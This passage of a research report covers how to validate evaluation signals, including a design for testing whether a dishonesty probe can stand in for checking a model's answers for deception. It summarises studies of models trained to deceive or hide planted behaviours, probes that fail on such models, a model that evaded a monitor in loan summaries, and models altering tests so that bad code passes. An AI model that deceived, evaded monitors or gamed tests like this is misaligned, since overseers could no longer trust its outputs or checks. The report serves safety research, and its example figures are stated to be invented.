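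The evaluation is then a surrogate for what happens to users. Companies usually validate an evaluation by checking that the judge agrees with people about individual answers, or that the scores rank models as people would. Neither check shows that a change that raises the score will help users. To show that, a company needs the trial-level association, which is how well a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on users. The company can estimate this only from many past changes for which it measured both effects.

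Schultzberg proves that this association is independent of Prentice's criterion, which requires that, once we know a user's surrogate value S, the version they received says nothing more about their outcome Y. In an invented set of changes, four kinds are equally common:

| Effect on S | Effect on Y of each extra point of S | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
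| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each kind of change, the whole effect on Y passes through S, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly. But a change that raises S by 2 is as likely to be harmful as one that raises it by 1, so a change's effect on S doesn't help predict its effect on Y.

A signal can also fail Prentice's criterion even though the effect on S perfectly predicts the effect on Y. Suppose every change adds the same amount to S as to Y, and S and Y also contain random noise, independent of each other. A user's own S is then only a noisy sign of which version they received, so knowing the version helps predict Y even when S is known, and the criterion fails for every change.

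A simulation by Dean and colleagues shows a less extreme version of the problem. Their AI model predicted an outcome from two measurements, and the treatment affected only the factor that one of them measured. When that measurement was noisy and the other exact, the predictions explained 51 percent of the variation in outcomes among untreated patients but underestimated the treatment's effect by 0.53 units. When the noise was in the other measurement, the predictions were equally accurate for untreated patients, but the error in the estimated treatment effect was only 0.01.

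Dean and colleagues found a similar difference in real patients. The breast cancer treatments anthracyclines and trastuzumab both raise the risk of heart failure, probably by different mechanisms. An AI model that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms estimated the added risk better for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab. After a correction based on the actual outcomes of half the patients, its estimates for both treatments agreed with those from a conventional analysis.

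### Noisy effects and biased judges

Sampling noise can make a good surrogate look bad. In Schultzberg's main example, an AI agent answers customer support questions, and the true effects of changes on the evaluation and on users have an R² of 0.6. Real differences between changes account for 80 percent of the variation in the measured evaluation effects, and for only 50 percent of the variation in the measured user effects. A calculation that ignores the noise therefore gives

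0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that saw an R² of 0.24 might abandon a useful evaluation. Subtracting the known sampling variances before calculating R² corrects for the noise. Schultzberg simulated 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements. The uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.13, and the corrected estimate averaged about 0.53.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated, but they may be correlated if a company calculates both from the same user sessions. When Schultzberg gave the errors a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 looked like 0.98.

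A biased judge causes a different problem, which a larger sample cannot fix. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of good answers and fails 95 percent of bad ones, whichever version wrote them. It then shrinks every effect to 85 percent of its true size but never reverses one. Now suppose that a change raises the share of good answers from 63 to 65 percent, but the judge passes only 87 percent of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The pass rates are

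old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent

new version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent

A true improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points, and testing more answers would only make the company more confident in the wrong result. The company can correct this bias if people label some answers from both versions.

### Audits after adoption

Schultzberg uses the estimated relationship to set a rule with three possible decisions. In the support example, the company releases a change without an A/B test if the chance that it doesn't help users is at most 10 percent. This requires the evaluation score to improve by at least 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect. The company drops a change if the score falls by 3.02 points or more, and runs an A/B test on anything in between. Under this rule, it decides about a fifth of changes without a test.

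Once the company adopts the rule, it stops measuring how the changes it releases untested affect users. Schultzberg simulated a case in which large gains in the evaluation stopped helping users partway through. From then on, 31 percent of the released changes failed to help, three times the promised rate. The company was still running A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but monitoring those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

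Random audits worked much better. When the company ran A/B tests on a random 40 percent of the changes that it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the problem in 96 percent of simulations, typically after three or four rounds of changes. The audits have to continue for as long as the company uses the rule, because the relationship can break at any time. For the same reason, a developer who accepts models based on a probe and no longer checks their answers needs to keep running random audits.

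Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was only 0.023. Noise would have reduced the observed R² by only about a third, so it doesn't explain the low value. The threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would need an A/B test under the rule.

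A weak relationship is unsurprising here because a headline that withholds information can attract more clicks. The Upworthy result is evidence that the method rejects a poor surrogate, but Schultzberg gives no real example of it approving a good one.

### A design for a dishonesty probe

The following design applies these methods to an interpretability signal. It is this report's own synthesis, not a published protocol, and the numbers in its example are invented.

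Suppose developers want to know whether a fall in the share of answers that a probe flags can replace checking those answers for deception. They start by writing down a context of use:

- **Population:** assistants with about 8 billion weights, answering prompts that state facts the assistant might be tempted to deny.
- **Intervention:** preference training or reinforcement learning with a frozen linear probe that reads a fixed copy of the original model and catches at least 90 percent of its lies.
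- **Purpose:** deciding which trained models go on to further safety tests. The signal does not replace those tests.

The training runs should cover the choices developers might make, including weak and strong KL penalties, short and long training, and several random seeds. Some runs should use settings that are likely to fail, because a study of only successful runs would miss an abrupt boundary between honest and deceptive models like the one Cundy and Gleave found.

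Training that passes gradients through the probe should be analyzed as a separate class. Schultzberg warns companies to define such classes before looking at the data. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the surrogate does not predict the outcome within either of two classes, but the pooled R² is 0.81 because one class has higher average effects on both the surrogate and the outcome.

To measure the outcome, people compare a random sample of each model's answers with the facts in the prompt, without seeing the probe's scores or knowing which model wrote each answer. A language-model judge can label more answers, as long as people measure its error rates separately for each trained model and it did not supply the probe's training labels. The developers should also measure the flagged rate and the deception rate on different prompts, so that chance errors in the two rates are unrelated.

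Measuring deception is harder when the prompt does not state the facts, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) addresses this by measuring honesty separately from accuracy, and reports that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) similarly asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases with full information and changed about a quarter of the labels.

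If a quarter of the honest answers and a quarter of the deceptive answers were mislabeled, every measured effect on deception would be half its true size (0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5). Developers would then need about four times as many labels to estimate the effect as precisely as they could with correct labels.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The original model deceives in 30 percent of its answers, and the probe flags 28 percent. Developers do eight training runs in each class. They calculate the flagged rate from 100,000 answers per model, which costs little. They calculate the deception rate from 2,000 labelled answers per trained model and 10,000 from the original. The standard error for a trained model's deception rate is about 0.9 percentage points. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell, with negative numbers for rises.

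| Run | Fixed copy: flagged rate | Fixed copy: deception | Gradient through probe: flagged rate | Gradient through probe: deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 14 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 20 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 22 | 5 |
| 7 | 14 | 11 | 24 | −2 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 26 | 1 |

R² is 0.91 with the fixed copy (0.94 after correcting for labelling noise) and 0.03 with gradients through the probe. The gradient runs have better flagged rates, but deception falls by only 1.5 points on average. Pooling all sixteen runs would give an R² of 0.05, which would lead the developers to discard a signal that works well for one kind of training.

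The fitted line for the fixed-copy runs is

fall in deception = 0.94 × fall in flagged rate − 0.46

The correlation is 0.95, but with eight runs its 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 0.75. That leaves the signal's validity unclear by IQWiG's thresholds, so the developers use the surrogate threshold effect, which is 5.1 points. If the flagged rate fell by more than 5.1 points in a new run of this class, the run probably reduced deception.

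The rule also needs an upper limit of 16 points, the largest fall in the study. A larger fall would require stronger training than anyone has tested, and the probe is most likely to fail under training that strong.

All eight comparisons use the same estimate of the original model's deception rate, so an error of 0.5 points in that estimate would shift every measured effect on deception by 0.5 points, and the threshold by about as much. The developers therefore label more answers from the original model than from any other.

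The developers then test the rule on a new model from a different family, writing down their prediction before anyone labels the model's answers. If training lowers the flagged rate by 12 points, the line predicts that deception will fall by 10.8 points, with a 95 percent prediction interval from 6.6 to 15.1. One success would be weak evidence, because about half of all results would land in that interval even if falls in deception had no connection with the flagged rate, provided they varied as much as they did in the study. Three runs that lower the flagged rate by 2, 12 and 16 points are a stronger test, because all three results would land in their intervals by chance only about 6 percent of the time.

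After adopting the rule, the developers continue labelling answers from a random share of the models that pass. They also should not keep adjusting a training run until its flagged rate just clears the threshold. Schultzberg notes that teams who make such adjustments accept many changes near the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

A real study could easily turn out worse than this example. Cundy and Gleave's probe flagged very few answers from either the honest or the deceptive models after reinforcement learning. When results fall into two such groups, a straight line fitted to them can mislead. Schultzberg simulated a mixture of two kinds of change that the company could not tell apart. The method estimated R² almost correctly, but 26 percent of the changes released under it failed to help users, against a promised maximum of 10 percent. Developers should therefore look at the individual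 runs as well as the summary figures.

### Models with planted behaviours

Some traits are hard to detect in ordinary answers, but researchers can know a trait is there if they plant it themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was then trained not to admit it. A validation study could start with models like these, apply training meant to remove the behaviour, and compare the change in the signal with the change in the behaviour.

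The results of such a study might depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. Half the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Among models that had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, interpretability tools raised an automated auditor's success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the document-trained models but left it at about 34 percent on the conversation-trained ones.

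Some of these models showed their behaviour more strongly than others, which could explain part of the difference. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

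Detection rates still varied widely with how a model acquired its quirk. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41 percent of the time on average. When the researchers trained new models on the outputs of the first set, the rate fell to 16 percent, and it was below 6 percent if the first model had acquired its quirk through preference training. The rate was also low, at 11 percent, when the researchers added the quirk to a model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how real traits arise.

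Random variation probably does not explain these gaps, since changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested. But the models had only about a billion weights, and the gaps may differ in larger models or for harmful traits. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing interpretability tools on models that were built in many ways but show the behaviour equally strongly. The way researchers planted a behaviour is therefore part of a validation study's context of use.

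A further problem with planted deception is that a model that has learned to say something false is lying only if it believes otherwise. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also found that the standard Llama 3.3 70B, with no planted behaviour, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar traits on 17 to 27 percent of yes-or-no questions.

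Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose answers deny a belief stated in their chain of thought. They tested three lie detectors that do not read the chain of thought, including two probes. On ordinary models prompted to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on truthful answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. One of the probes worked well when a prompt produced the behaviour but failed when training produced it, even though nobody had trained the models against that probe.

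A detector that read the chain of thought still scored 0.82, but the researchers had also used the chain of thought to verify the model's beliefs. This circularity is hard to avoid because researchers can't prove that a model is lying without some way to detect what it believes. Their test cases will therefore include only lies that somebody can detect.

According to *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), planting a behaviour may damage a model in other ways. A commenter considers most of the evidence for this weak, but reports that training reasoning models on answers without reasoning can badly damage their ability to reason.

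### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Researchers have no agreed way to establish that a model has a hidden aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. Its summaries could be identical whether it had planned to mislead the monitor or had just acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

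Planted behaviours do not solve this problem, because researchers still have to work out the trained model's beliefs and goals. Role-play makes this harder. Smith and colleagues found that a model that had adopted a false identity in response to a MASK prompt almost always dropped it when told to stop role-playing, so its false statements may have been role-play rather than lies. They see more promise in specifying behaviours people can check, such as altering a software test so that bad code passes.

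A study like the one above could validate a probe for such behaviours, but not one for hidden aims, because nobody can measure the outcome. In the FDA's terms, a probe for hidden aims would remain a candidate surrogate, or at best a reasonably likely one if researchers understood the mechanism well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same two options for any training proxy. Researchers can either learn to evaluate the true task better or understand model generalisation well enough to predict the result without evaluating it. Torcetrapib shows the risk of relying on the second option, because its mechanism had looked well supported.

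Unlike a drug, training also optimizes the score directly. The length and strength of training are therefore part of the treatment being tested, and a relationship that holds after a short run may not hold after a long one. This happened in one of Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs with a correctness probe.

Schultzberg's method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which the paper calls its strongest assumption. This assumption is harder to defend for training, since developers often adopt a new method because it does something the old ones did not.

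In other respects, models are much easier to study than patients. Every run can start from an identical copy of the model, so differences in results cannot come from differences between subjects. Developers can also repeat a run with another random seed. Although no ethics committee would allow the equivalent in a drug trial, developers can deliberately continue training until the probe fails and then set a limit well below that point.

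Developers can also test principal surrogacy directly, which medical researchers cannot do, by comparing a model's answers to the same prompts before and after training. If deception changes on prompts where the probe's score stays the same, training is affecting deception in a way the probe does not detect. Passing this test would cover only the prompts tested, and serious deception might occur only on rare prompts.

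Cost limits these advantages for the largest models. A developer can afford to train an 8-billion-parameter model dozens of times but not a leading one, so most of the evidence would have to come from smaller models. Szablewski and colleagues found that switching between two base models of similar size sometimes changed which training methods produced the most interpretable models. A signal validated on small models would therefore need at least one test on the large model to confirm it, with people labelling that model's answers.
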